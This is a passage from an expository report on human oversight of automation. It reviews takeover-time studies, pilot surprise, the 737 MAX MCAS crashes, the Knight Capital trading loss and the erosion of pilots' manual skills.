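| 12:07 | Slow | 1 min 30 s | Shut down |

The slow operator loses no remedies with the early sign, but the quick operator loses two with the late one. Someone with the early sign would have to take six minutes and 45 seconds to decide, nine times as long as the quick operator, to be as badly off.

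A second lost before the first sign matters as much as a second lost after it. The late sign causes more delay here because automation can hide a fault for minutes, while the two operators' reactions differ by only 45 seconds. If nothing had hidden the fault, the operator's speed might have mattered more. The example also favors the operator who gets the late sign. By 12:07 the fault has had longer to spread, so under the escalation principle she would probably need more than 45 seconds to make sense of it.

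Adding up the stages overstates the time people need when the stages overlap. Shorrock, in *On Being Prepared to Be Surprised*, a magazine interview from the winter of 2022–23, reports David Woods's view that people often act and diagnose at the same time. A pilot whose engine is losing power has to stabilise the aircraft before she knows the cause, and she learns something about the fault from how the aircraft responds to her corrections. The shuttle controllers did much the same when they changed the shutdown order.

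### How quickly drivers take over

Driving researchers have measured the first part of this process many times. In a typical experiment, a car drives itself while the person in the driver's seat reads or plays a game. The car then signals the driver to take over, usually because something is blocking the road.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies, with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from a critical event on the road, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The mean of 520 group averages was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

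In studies that compared a large time budget with a small one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had the large budget. People with time to spare may check their mirrors or adjust their seating position first. Takeover time therefore reflects both how fast people can act and how fast they think they need to.

Drivers take longer to resume control when the handover isn't urgent. In the experiment reported in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitored the car until it prompted them to take over, with no emergency. They took much longer than drivers in earlier, more urgent experiments. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, cite earlier work that put the median difference at 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing.

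Zhang and colleagues also found that holding a device in the hand added 1.33 seconds, while a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, which is a large practice effect for a response that takes less than three seconds on average. Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people in more than one condition.

### Fast but rough

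A driver who touches the brake after two seconds may still not know what is in the next lane. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) studied what drivers did after they reacted. BMW employees worked on a visual task in the company's driving simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway at 120 kilometres an hour. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and would alert them if they were needed.

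Then the vehicle in front swerved aside and revealed an accident in the drivers' lane, just as a tone and an icon signalled them to take over. One group was five seconds (about 167 metres) from the accident, and the other was seven seconds (about 233 metres) away. A comparison group drove the same road by hand, with no warning tone.

Drivers given five seconds' warning began to steer after an average of 2.27 seconds, and drivers given seven seconds began after 3.65. The seven-second group therefore used about 1.4 of their two extra seconds before steering, and had only about 0.6 more for the manoeuvre. In the five-second group, three drivers made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Few drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The experimenters had left the middle lane empty, but on a real road another car might have been there.

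Drivers who took over from the automation manoeuvred more roughly than those who had been driving by hand. With five seconds' warning, their peak acceleration averaged 6.8 metres per second squared, against 2.9 for the manual drivers. With seven seconds, the figures were 5.7 and 1.8. Drivers who took over with seven seconds' warning had more time left after reacting than manual drivers with five, yet their manoeuvres were still rougher. This suggests that they lacked a picture of the traffic that the manual drivers had already built up. The evidence is thin, though, because the analysis included only 28 drivers in the automated condition and 13 in the manual one.

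Gold and colleagues conclude that people with less warning react faster but generally worse. Their evidence is stronger for the faster reactions than for the worse ones. The difference in acceleration between the five- and seven-second groups was too small to rule out chance, so the evidence for worse takeovers is mainly the extra braking, needless stops and skipped checks.

More recent writing can overstate the evidence that longer time budgets improve takeover quality. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) credits the 129-study meta-analysis with finding that longer budgets generally lead to slower takeovers and better performance. But Zhang and colleagues said that their meta-analysis covered only takeover time. They did report that an earlier review, of only eleven studies, had linked longer budgets to better takeovers.

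### From first reaction to steady control

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) observed drivers for a minute after the automation switched off. Participants travelled along a simulated motorway with a target speed of 70 miles an hour. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, so drivers could learn to expect it. In another, it switched off when eye-tracking cameras indicated that the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more.

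Drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, whether or not they could predict when the automation would switch off. That is roughly 13 to 15 times the average takeover time in the meta-analysis, and at 70 miles an hour a car covers more than a kilometre in that time. After about the first ten seconds, drivers had steadier control when they could predict the switch-off. They also looked at the road ahead more consistently.

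Being able to predict the switch-off may not be the whole reason for the difference. In the eye-tracking drive, the automation switched off only when people had been looking away, so they were both unprepared and inattentive. (The participant numbers are also inconsistent: 46 people completed the study, 12 had missing data, and the results cover 37.)

An engineer who allows three seconds for a takeover has allowed for the driver's first movement of the wheel or pedal, but the driver may not drive normally for some time afterwards. The result does not show that the driver is dangerous for 40 seconds, because a car can wander a little in its lane without hitting anything, and nothing in these moments required an emergency manoeuvre.

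### Why the laboratory figures are hard to use

Nearly all of these experiments took place in simulators. Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Simulator participants know they are in an experiment and usually know what sort of thing will happen. Gold and colleagues' drivers had heard the takeover request in a practice drive, and Merat and colleagues' drivers had already taken part in two earlier studies of automation.

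Researchers disagree about whether people respond faster or slower in simulators than in real vehicles. Woods told Shorrock that pilots always respond to abnormal events faster in a simulator than in the air, and that a response of five to ten seconds might double in real flight. This is an expert's rough estimate, given without measurements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers in a simulator may respond more slowly because they feel no real danger. Since both effects are plausible, nobody can convert simulator times into road times by multiplying by a fixed number.

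The average takeover time also looks better than it should because it leaves out drivers who never responded. It hides the slowest drivers too, such as someone who has fallen asleep, and they are the most likely to crash. Suppose one driver in 1,000 takes longer than the warning allows. An experiment with 30 people has a 97 per cent chance of including no such driver, while a fleet with 10,000 takeovers a day would average ten of them daily. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't be used to propose a safe time budget, which is a problem for anyone who has to write one into law.

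### Surprise

Unlike most participants in takeover experiments, pilots and drivers at work usually aren't waiting for something to happen, so an unexpected event can disrupt them by startling or surprising them. Startle is a physical reaction to something sudden and threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the realisation that events don't match what you thought was going on. A pilot can be surprised without being startled, for example when she slowly realises that the aircraft should have started its descent by now.

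*Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) draws on 48 cases of surprise collected in interviews with 20 airline pilots. The researchers describe recovery as finding a new "frame", an explanation that makes sense of what the pilot is seeing. Pilots had trouble when the signs were subtle, when they weren't sure what the automation was doing, and when they had several tasks to finish in a short time. People may also explain away odd readings to fit the old frame. The researchers treat the pilots' stories as approximate because memory is unreliable, and draw no statistics from them.

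An experiment by Casner and colleagues, which Rankin and colleagues cite, suggests why training doesn't always help. Pilots quickly recognised abnormal events in a familiar training scenario and knew what to do, but when similar events came up in a different context, they failed to recognise them or recall the right response.

Pilots also find it hard to recognise a warning that keeps disappearing. Clewley and Nixon (2021), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, tested 65 pilots from one European airline with two warnings from the aircraft they flew. The warning for low pressure in the de-icing system comes up regularly, while the one for a fault in the system that senses the aircraft's attitude and heading is rare. Pilots saw each warning either steadily for two seconds or in two one-second bursts, then had 15 seconds to identify it from six choices.

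| Warning | How it appeared | Correct answers (of 65) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Steady | 64 | 6.96 s |
| Common | Intermittent | 64 | 7.29 s |
| Rare | Steady | 42 | 8.91 s |
| Rare | Intermittent | 27 | 11.34 s |

The interruptions barely affected the pilots' recognition of the common warning. With the rare warning, they reduced the number of correct answers by another 15 and slowed responses by nearly two and a half seconds, although the warning was on the screen for the same total time. Random guessing would have been right one time in six. The group did better than that even in the worst condition, though by less than one might hope.

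Clewley and Nixon had in mind accidents such as the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, in which ice on the speed sensors made cockpit indications switch between believable and unbelievable values. They count about 30 changes across the aircraft's systems in the first 99 seconds. They also draw on Landman and colleagues (2017), who found that pilots are more likely to do the wrong thing when surprised and argue that finding a new frame takes mental effort. If the readings keep changing, a frame that fits them may soon stop fitting.

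The experiment has limits as evidence about surprise. The pilots took the test online, with no aircraft to fly, and they knew each trial would contain something to identify. Clewley and Nixon used only one common warning and one rare one, so some other difference between the two might explain part of the result. The experiment shows that people struggle to recognise rare, unsteady warnings even when they are waiting for them, and real surprise would presumably make recognition harder.

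Full simulations come closer to a real flight. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, analysed airline crews in two scenarios, with 12 crews flying a simulated Boeing 747 and ten an Airbus A330. (The analysis is new, but reports on the experiments themselves date from 2016 and 2018.)

The 747 crews had to abandon a landing because the wind changed. As they climbed away, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading, and then a bird strike knocked out one engine and damaged two more. The A330 crews had an overheating engine, followed by a lightning strike that left the automatic throttle working in only some modes. The scenario's designers had invented this failure, so no manual described it. Meanwhile, bad weather was closing in on the airport the crews had just left, and they had to decide where to land.

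Woltjer and colleagues sorted what each crew did into four layers, from small corrections to the flight path up to setting goals such as where to land. Crews who performed well moved often and regularly between the layers, and the analysis agreed with ratings by industry experts. The analysis doesn't establish that moving between layers made the crews better, since having the aircraft under control gives a crew more time to think about where to land. A crew still struggling to hold a heading may have no attention left for that decision, even as the weather moves towards the airport.

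## Why is taking control back often not enough?

An operator who notices a fault in time and understands it still has to get the system to do something else. The usual safeguard is an off switch, so that if the automation goes wrong, the operator can disconnect it and do the job by hand. Four obstacles can prevent this from working, and one invented hospital example illustrates them all.

A nurse sees that a patient's blood pressure is falling. An automatic controller is adjusting two drug pumps, using a pressure sensor that wrongly reads high. The nurse may not know which drug is lowering the pressure. If she works that out, she may want to halve the dose but have to choose between the controller's dose and none at all. If she injects a drug to raise the pressure, the controller may counteract it by delivering more of the drug that lowers pressure. If she stops both pumps, the drugs already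 delivered are still in the patient's blood.

An operator may not know which subsystem is acting, may have no command that does what she wants, may have less power over the controls than the automation, or may take over a situation that nobody can fix manually. These obstacles need different remedies. For example, a better display would help a nurse find the right pump, but it wouldn't remove the drug already in the patient.

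### All or nothing

Woods and Sarter object to designs that allow only full automation or full manual control. They compare this to working with a partner who only offers "either you do it or I'll do it".

An operator with only these two choices has to take over the whole job just as it gets harder. Until she does, she can't use what she knows to improve what the machine does, even though she may have seen that conditions have moved outside the range it can handle. Better displays alone don't solve this. A pilot might see exactly why a planning program chose a bad route and still have no way to correct it except to plan the whole route herself.

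Woods and Sarter want operators to be able to redirect part of the work. Sometimes an operator needs to dictate one portion in detail, and sometimes only to push the whole solution in a general direction. The pilot might tell the program to avoid one storm and leave the rest of the route to it. Woods and Sarter admit that providing for all these cases is difficult. They base their objection to all-or-nothing systems on earlier work in space operations, electronic troubleshooting and aviation, but they don't say how much worse those systems performed.

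An off switch is quick, and the operator can use it without understanding the fault. One training manager told Woods and Sarter that the most important thing to learn was when to click the automation off. The switch works best when the system can stop safely. A factory machine usually can, but an airliner in flight can't, so somebody has to fly it from the moment the autopilot disconnects.

Pilots also put off using the switch. Woods and Sarter heard of pilots who spent too long trying to make one mode work when a simpler method would have done. The pilots explained that the automation hadn't done what it was supposed to, so they had tried to get it to do what they had programmed. This is a sensible response to a typing mistake, but each attempt takes time, and a pilot who then gives up has to fly by hand with less time left.

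Sometimes the automation returns control by itself. *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned* (Sheridan and Nadler, 2006) describes the crash of an ATR-72, a twin-propeller airliner, near Chicago in 1994. More ice had built up on the right wing than on the left, and the autopilot was countering a tendency to turn right. The crew could see the ice but did not know about the correction. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disconnected as designed, and the aircraft rolled sharply to the right with its nose dropping. The crew then had full manual control but could not recover the aircraft.

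### Recovering without a diagnosis

Most recoveries go better than that. In *Beyond Automation Surprises*, Nikolic and Sarter (2005) studied how pilots recover after the automation has taken them somewhere they didn't want to go. Twelve airline pilots each flew a simulated Boeing 747-400 for an hour, with a co-pilot working for the researchers. The flight included an unexpected and difficult instruction to climb, and two events that tested whether pilots knew which mode the automation was in. The researchers then traced, step by step, how each pilot dealt with the resulting disturbances to the flight path.

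All the pilots struggled at some point, but overall they completed the flight successfully. Their methods of recovery varied widely, and captains did not perform significantly better or worse than first officers. The pilots rarely tried to find out why the automation had behaved as it did, which Nikolic and Sarter attribute to gaps in their knowledge of the automation and a lack of time. Weak feedback also made pilots slower to notice a disturbance, so it was more severe by the time they began to correct it.

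Pilots can sometimes reasonably skip the diagnosis. If an aircraft is climbing too slowly, a pilot can select a simpler mode or fly the climb by hand, and it matters little which line of the flight computer was wrong. But this works only if the pilot's response removes the cause. Disconnecting the autopilot doesn't help if a different subsystem is moving the controls.

The study is too small to show how often pilots recover in this way. The researchers also chose events to probe gaps in pilots' knowledge, and their co-pilot was acting a role. Still, the study does show that a successful recovery is weak evidence that the pilot understood the problem.

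### The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The accidents killed 346 people. Between them, the two crews faced all four obstacles.

A 737 pilot can raise or lower the nose in two ways. Moving the control column moves the elevators, which are hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. Trimming tilts the stabiliser, the larger horizontal surface that the elevators are attached to, so that the aircraft stays level without constant pressure on the column. An electric motor normally does the trimming. If the stabiliser moves far enough in the wrong direction, the pilot can't correct for it with the elevators.

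Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high. MCAS trimmed the nose down when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing loses lift if this angle gets too large. MCAS used only one sensor, so a single false reading could set it off.

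The Indonesian investigators, whom AirInsight quotes, concluded that MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up, and that it could move the stabiliser by as much as 2.5 degrees. Pilots normally take control by disconnecting the autopilot, but on the MAX this met one of the conditions for MCAS to act.

Each push lasted up to ten seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but if the sensor still read high, MCAS began again five seconds after they let go. Dekker and Woods add that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than those switches could move it back.

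Suppose a pilot who is busy with alarms lets each push run its full 2.5 degrees and then reverses only 2 degrees of it. After five pushes, the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place, as if she had left one whole push uncorrected. If each correction takes her ten seconds, this happens in about two minutes. She can stay level by undoing every push completely, but she has to keep doing so for as long as the sensor is wrong, while also running checklists and talking to air traffic control.

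Before the first accident, Boeing's manuals and training did not describe MCAS by name. Boeing had decided that a malfunction was not serious enough to need its more rigorous safety analysis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), the company also assumed that a crew would deal with a malfunction correctly within three seconds. Drivers in the takeover experiments took nearly that long, on average, just to begin responding, even though an alarm told most of them to take over.

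Airliners can carry an alert that shows when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree. Dekker and Woods report that it was not working on 80 per cent of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this before the Lion Air crash, but the FAA found out only afterwards.

#### Lion Air

The Lion Air aircraft had the same trouble on its previous flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta. Its replacement angle-of-attack sensor was misaligned. According to FlightGlobal, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started as the aircraft lifted off, and the trim began repeatedly running nose-down. The crew worked through several checklists, including one for a runaway stabiliser, and used the cutoff switches to turn off the electric trim motor. This stopped MCAS, although nobody had told them it existed.

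The captain then flew on to Jakarta with the stick shaker still going, a decision the investigators called "highly unusual". The log contained no record of the stick shaker or the runaway-stabiliser checklist, so the engineers in Jakarta and the next crew did not know about the fault's most important symptoms or the remedy that had worked.

On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down and the captain repeatedly trimmed it back up. Neither pilot used the cut-out switches. Eventually the first officer took over, saying "I have control", and within seconds the aircraft entered its final dive. The ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records that it hit the water about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died.

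The captain had therefore been able to keep the aircraft under control for some time without identifying the cause. The pilots in Nikolic and Sarter's simulator also recovered without a diagnosis, but their corrections lasted, while the captain had to keep repeating his. He also could not explain the cause to the first officer because he did not know it himself.

#### Ethiopian Airlines

The second crew had more information. On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that pointed pilots to existing procedures for a false angle-of-attack reading. The next day, the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to put runaway-trim procedures into the flight manual, as the Aviation Safety Network reports. The captain of flight 302, who was 29, was also experienced, with 8,122 flying hours, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

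When a false reading set off MCAS soon after take-off, the crew used the cut-out switches. These disconnected the trim motor from both MCAS and the pilots' own electric trim. The pilots needed to stop the automatic trimming but keep their own electric trim, and they had no practical way to do that.

They were left with the manual trim wheel, which a pilot turns by hand to move the stabiliser. MCAS had already tilted the stabiliser nose-down, and the aircraft was flying very fast. The force of the air on a surface grows roughly with the square of the speed:

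$$F \propto v^2$$

At 300 knots, the air pushes on the tail 2.25 times as hard as at 200. The pilots were also adding to the load the wheel had to overcome by pulling back on the column to keep the nose up, and they could not turn the wheel far enough.

Their remaining option was to switch the electric trim back on, which let MCAS run the motor again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board. The recommended procedure of trimming with the wheel might have worked if they had used it earlier, while the aircraft was slower and the stabiliser closer to its normal position.

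### How much did the crews contribute?

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official account of the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's transport safety committee, lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). One of them, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, is that the pilots could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls. The report attributes this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to how the pilots flew by hand, carried out checklists and communicated. The same weaknesses had shown up earlier in training.

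Dekker and Woods do not discuss those training records. In their account, the Lion Air pilots had no help understanding what was happening and no guidance on how to stop a system they had never heard of. Dekker and Woods also warn against judging the crew with hindsight.

The flight from Denpasar counts against the strongest version of that view. Its crew hadn't heard of MCAS either, but the runaway-stabiliser checklist gave them guidance they could use, and it saved them. However, they knew that engineers had just worked on the aircraft, which the investigators thought "may have helped", and one success doesn't tell us how most crews would have done. If half of all crews would have found the switches in time, one crew could easily succeed and the next fail, and the system would still be badly designed because the other half couldn't stop it.

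Dekker and Woods also attribute the failure of the trim wheel on the Ethiopian flight to the speed of the dive that MCAS had commanded. The engines were still at take-off power, which added speed and made the wheel even harder to turn. An assessment of the crew's part in the accident should include both that they could have reduced the power and that the stick shaker, false speed readings and repeated dives were competing for their attention.

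Better flying might have saved either aircraft, but Boeing seems to have been wrong to count on it. A designer who assumes that pilots will respond correctly within three seconds needs to know that nearly every crew can do so, including crews with weak training records.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Nobody at Knight Capital had to fight the automation physically, so the problem there was different. Knight was a US broker that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its order-routing program made trades that nobody wanted, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described what happened in an order against Knight, which settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

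The program, called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), SMARS still contained code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares already traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

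In July 2012, Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg on seven of the eight SMARS servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked his work. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. Another part of Knight's system had registered that they were, but did not pass this on to SMARS.

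In roughly 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares and having sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 per cent.

#### Ninety-seven emails

From about 8:01, well before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A different batch of orders had triggered the emails, but the cause was the same missing code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. If someone had read and understood the first one, Knight would have had nearly an hour and a half to fix the server before losing any money.

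At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account called the 33 Account. Because several parts of the firm put trades into this account, they could not quickly tell which one was responsible. The monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit or sound an alarm when the account exceeded it. The screen also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures wrong. By the end, Knight's unwanted positions were worth more than 3,000 times the limit.

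Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. It also had no procedures for halting SMARS when the program behaved strangely or for guiding staff through a serious incident. The technology team tried to find the fault while the program kept trading.

One of their attempts made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Orders reaching those servers then activated Power Peg as well, so the fault spread from one server to all eight. Going back to the previous version is a standard response when new software misbehaves, and it would have been sensible if the new code had been the cause. Their mistake was much like that of a pilot who disconnects the wrong subsystem, except that it also strengthened the faulty one.

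Stopping the program did not undo the damage either. Knight still owned billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want and owed billions more, and its losses on these positions came to about $10 million for each minute of trading. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle SEC charges, in the agency's first case under its rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

### Were these just ordinary faults?

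An engineer might reply that none of this needs a theory of strong and silent automation. MCAS should have compared two sensors, and Knight should have had a second technician check the servers. Engineers knew about both precautions long before the accidents, and each would probably have prevented the accident in question.

Considerable evidence supports this reply. Sheridan and Nadler reviewed 37 failures involving people and automation in aircraft, ships, chemical plants, hospitals and elsewhere, and concluded that relatively simple oversights in hardware, software, procedures or training had caused most of them. Flying has also become safer as such oversights have been corrected. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Mode Awareness and Energy State Management Aspects of Flight Deck Automation* (2008) says automation has contributed substantially to the long improvement in airline safety.

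The months between the two MAX crashes may be the best argument for ordinary fixes. After the Lion Air accident, Boeing and the FAA left the single-sensor design in service and told pilots what to do if it failed. They relied on pilots to contain a known fault, and 157 more people died. Grounding the aircraft until MCAS used two sensors would probably have saved those people, regardless of anyone's views on directability.

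Dekker and Woods accept that each fault has its own fix, but argue that supervision keeps failing even as the faults change. An organisation that repairs only the latest fault is unprepared for the next one, which will probably be somewhere else. The cases below, two of them from Sheridan and Nadler's review, give this argument some support.

| Case | Initial fault or event | Ordinary fix | Obstacle to a rescue |
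|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed L-1011, Florida, 1972 | The autopilot's altitude hold was off by accident | An alert that the crew must silence | Nothing clearly signalled the change |
| Airbus A300, off Florida, 1990s | The automatic throttles had disconnected | An alert that the crew must silence | A label changed colour and a light went out |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | One sensor gave a false reading | A comparison of two sensors | A hidden system, and switches that also removed the pilots' electric trim |
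| Knight Capital, 2012 | One server lacked the new code | A second technician's check | No alarm, no clear source and no automatic stop |

The two Florida cases show that the industry can know of an ordinary fix but not apply it everywhere the problem could occur. In 1972, the L-1011 crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice the aircraft slowly descending into the Everglades. About two decades later, the A300 crew thought the automatic throttles were controlling their speed, and the aircraft slowed by almost 40 knots and stalled. Other aircraft already had the fix, which was a throttle warning that a pilot had to silence.

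Knight had a similar gap. One of its trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for certain strategies that exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but SMARS had no equivalent.

In a statement quoted in Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report*, Boeing promised changes to stop these flight-control conditions from "ever happening again". The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once for each high reading, and lets pilots overpower it with the control column. Boeing would not have needed the last two changes if a bad sensor had been the whole problem, as the ordinary-fault reply suggests.

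Dekker and Woods's position also has weaknesses. They chose cases that ended badly, so we can't tell from them how often supervisors make unreported rescues of such systems. Like "failure of coordination", "failure of supervision" needs a testable prediction. One such prediction is that better supervision will prevent harm from faults nobody has yet identified, which a second sensor can't do.

How much this matters depends on how many such faults there are. Imagine a system with 40 hidden faults, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a crisis in any year. On average, it will have 0.40 crises a year. Repairing one fault after it appears lowers that to 0.39. A change that lets operators recover from half of all crises, whatever the cause, lowers the number that end in disaster to 0.20 a year. But if one fault causes most of the crises, as a badly designed sensor connection might, repairing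 it could do more good than any improvement to the controls, and the repair should come first.

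## How much skill do operators lose when the automation does the work?

An operator who takes over from automation has to do a job it usually does for her. Bainbridge expected her to do it badly, because skills fade without use. "Skill" covers several things, though. Her hands may have become clumsy on the controls. She may have lost the thinking skills she used to work out where the aircraft was, what came next and which instrument to doubt. Or she may never have learned the job, because the automation was already doing it when she started work.

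People usually recover a lapsed skill faster than a beginner learns it, so the lapse hardly matters when they have a few hours to practice. Suppose a pilot needs four practice approaches of ten minutes each to fly as well as she once did. In a simulator, that takes 40 minutes. If the autopilot fails eight minutes before touchdown, she has to land on the first of those four approaches, which is probably the worst. Lapsed manual skill makes her corrections rougher, and lapsed diagnostic skill can use up the available time before she corrects anything. If she never learned the skill, she can't recover it, and she may not know that she lacks it.

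### Hands and thinking

Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at thinking tasks such as recalling procedures.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but mostly with the automation on. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how this affects their skills, using 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a NASA simulator, the pilots flew some stretches on autopilot and others by hand. In the hardest condition, they also flew without the flight director, a display that shows a pilot how to move the controls. In another part of the test, they navigated with radio beacons and charts instead of the flight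 computer. The experimenters also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally alert pilots to the fault.

| Task | Serious errors |
|---|---|
| Staying on course during the arrival, by hand with no flight director | 1 of 48 |
| Staying lined up with the runway, by hand with no flight director | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 of 16 |
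| Flying the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Holding altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |

The pilots made some errors at the controls. After abandoning a landing, they strayed more than ten knots from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases in one hand-flown condition and in 2 of 32 in the other. (The paper's text and table appear inconsistent about which condition included the flight director.) But they had more frequent and more serious problems with navigation. Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation tasks without an error, and four read a lower altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then did not descend to it.

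Pilots nearly always noticed that an instrument had failed but had more trouble working out what to do about it. When the experimenters blocked the system that measures airspeed, 15 of the 16 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Fourteen lowered the nose in response, but only five added power. Half the pilots then set off the warning at least three more times, and one set it off 13 times in all.

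About every two minutes during the flight, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their thinking skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but pilots whose minds wander in a simulator may always have been worse at navigation.

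No one tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so their loss of skill was not measured directly. It is still a reasonable inference, because all 16 said that they had once practised a lot with radio beacons and never did so now. The hand and thinking tasks may also have differed in difficulty from the start. The pilots were volunteers, and people who doubt their flying are probably less likely to volunteer for a test of it.

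### Recent practice and total hours

Other researchers have found more decay in manual skills. For his doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 pilots from one airline fly a demanding approach in a Boeing 737 simulator, with one engine out, a crosswind, and no working autopilot, flight director or automatic throttles. The pilots had just passed a licence check, but examiners judged 22 per cent of them tolerable and notably weaker than the rest.

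The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted several measures of their performance, while their total flying hours predicted none. The strongest link was with airspeed, which pilots with more recent practice held more steadily (a correlation of −0.44, after allowing for total hours). Recent practice therefore accounts for roughly a fifth of the differences in speed control that total hours don't explain.

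Ebbatson tested for links between recent practice and about 70 measures, and found 12 that were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about four. In all 12, more practice went with better flying, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it may explain some of the links. It is also unclear whether practice made the pilots better, because pilots can often choose whether to fly an approach by hand, and those who are good at it may do so more often.

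Long-haul pilots have less choice, because they make few landings. Haslbeck and Hoermann used this difference in *Flying the Needles* (2016), in which 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline flew an approach without autopilot or flight director, in a simulator of the aircraft type they normally flew. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) describes the same pilots in more detail.

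| Group | Average age | Years since flight school | Total flying hours | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 30.1 | 5.8 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 43.0 | 18.1 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 36.4 | 12.2 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 49.8 | 24.4 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and the type of route predicted accuracy better than anything else the researchers measured. They could largely rule out age as the explanation, because short-haul captains were older than long-haul first officers and had left flight school about six years earlier, yet belonged to the more accurate fleet.

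An earlier comparison gives an idea of the size of the gap. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues found that 7 of 27 long-haul captains strayed outside the limits for a licence test, against 2 of 30 short-haul first officers. The captains' typical deviations from the approach path were also more than twice as large. (The two studies probably share some pilots, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

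In both studies, the two groups of pilots flew different aircraft, which could explain some of the difference between them. The short-haul pilots flew the Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots flew the A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but neither study tested this by having the pilots switch aircraft. The studies also measured landings rather than time spent with the autopilot on. Pilots who land three times a month would get little practice even in an aircraft with no automation, so part of the effect comes from the long-haul timetable.

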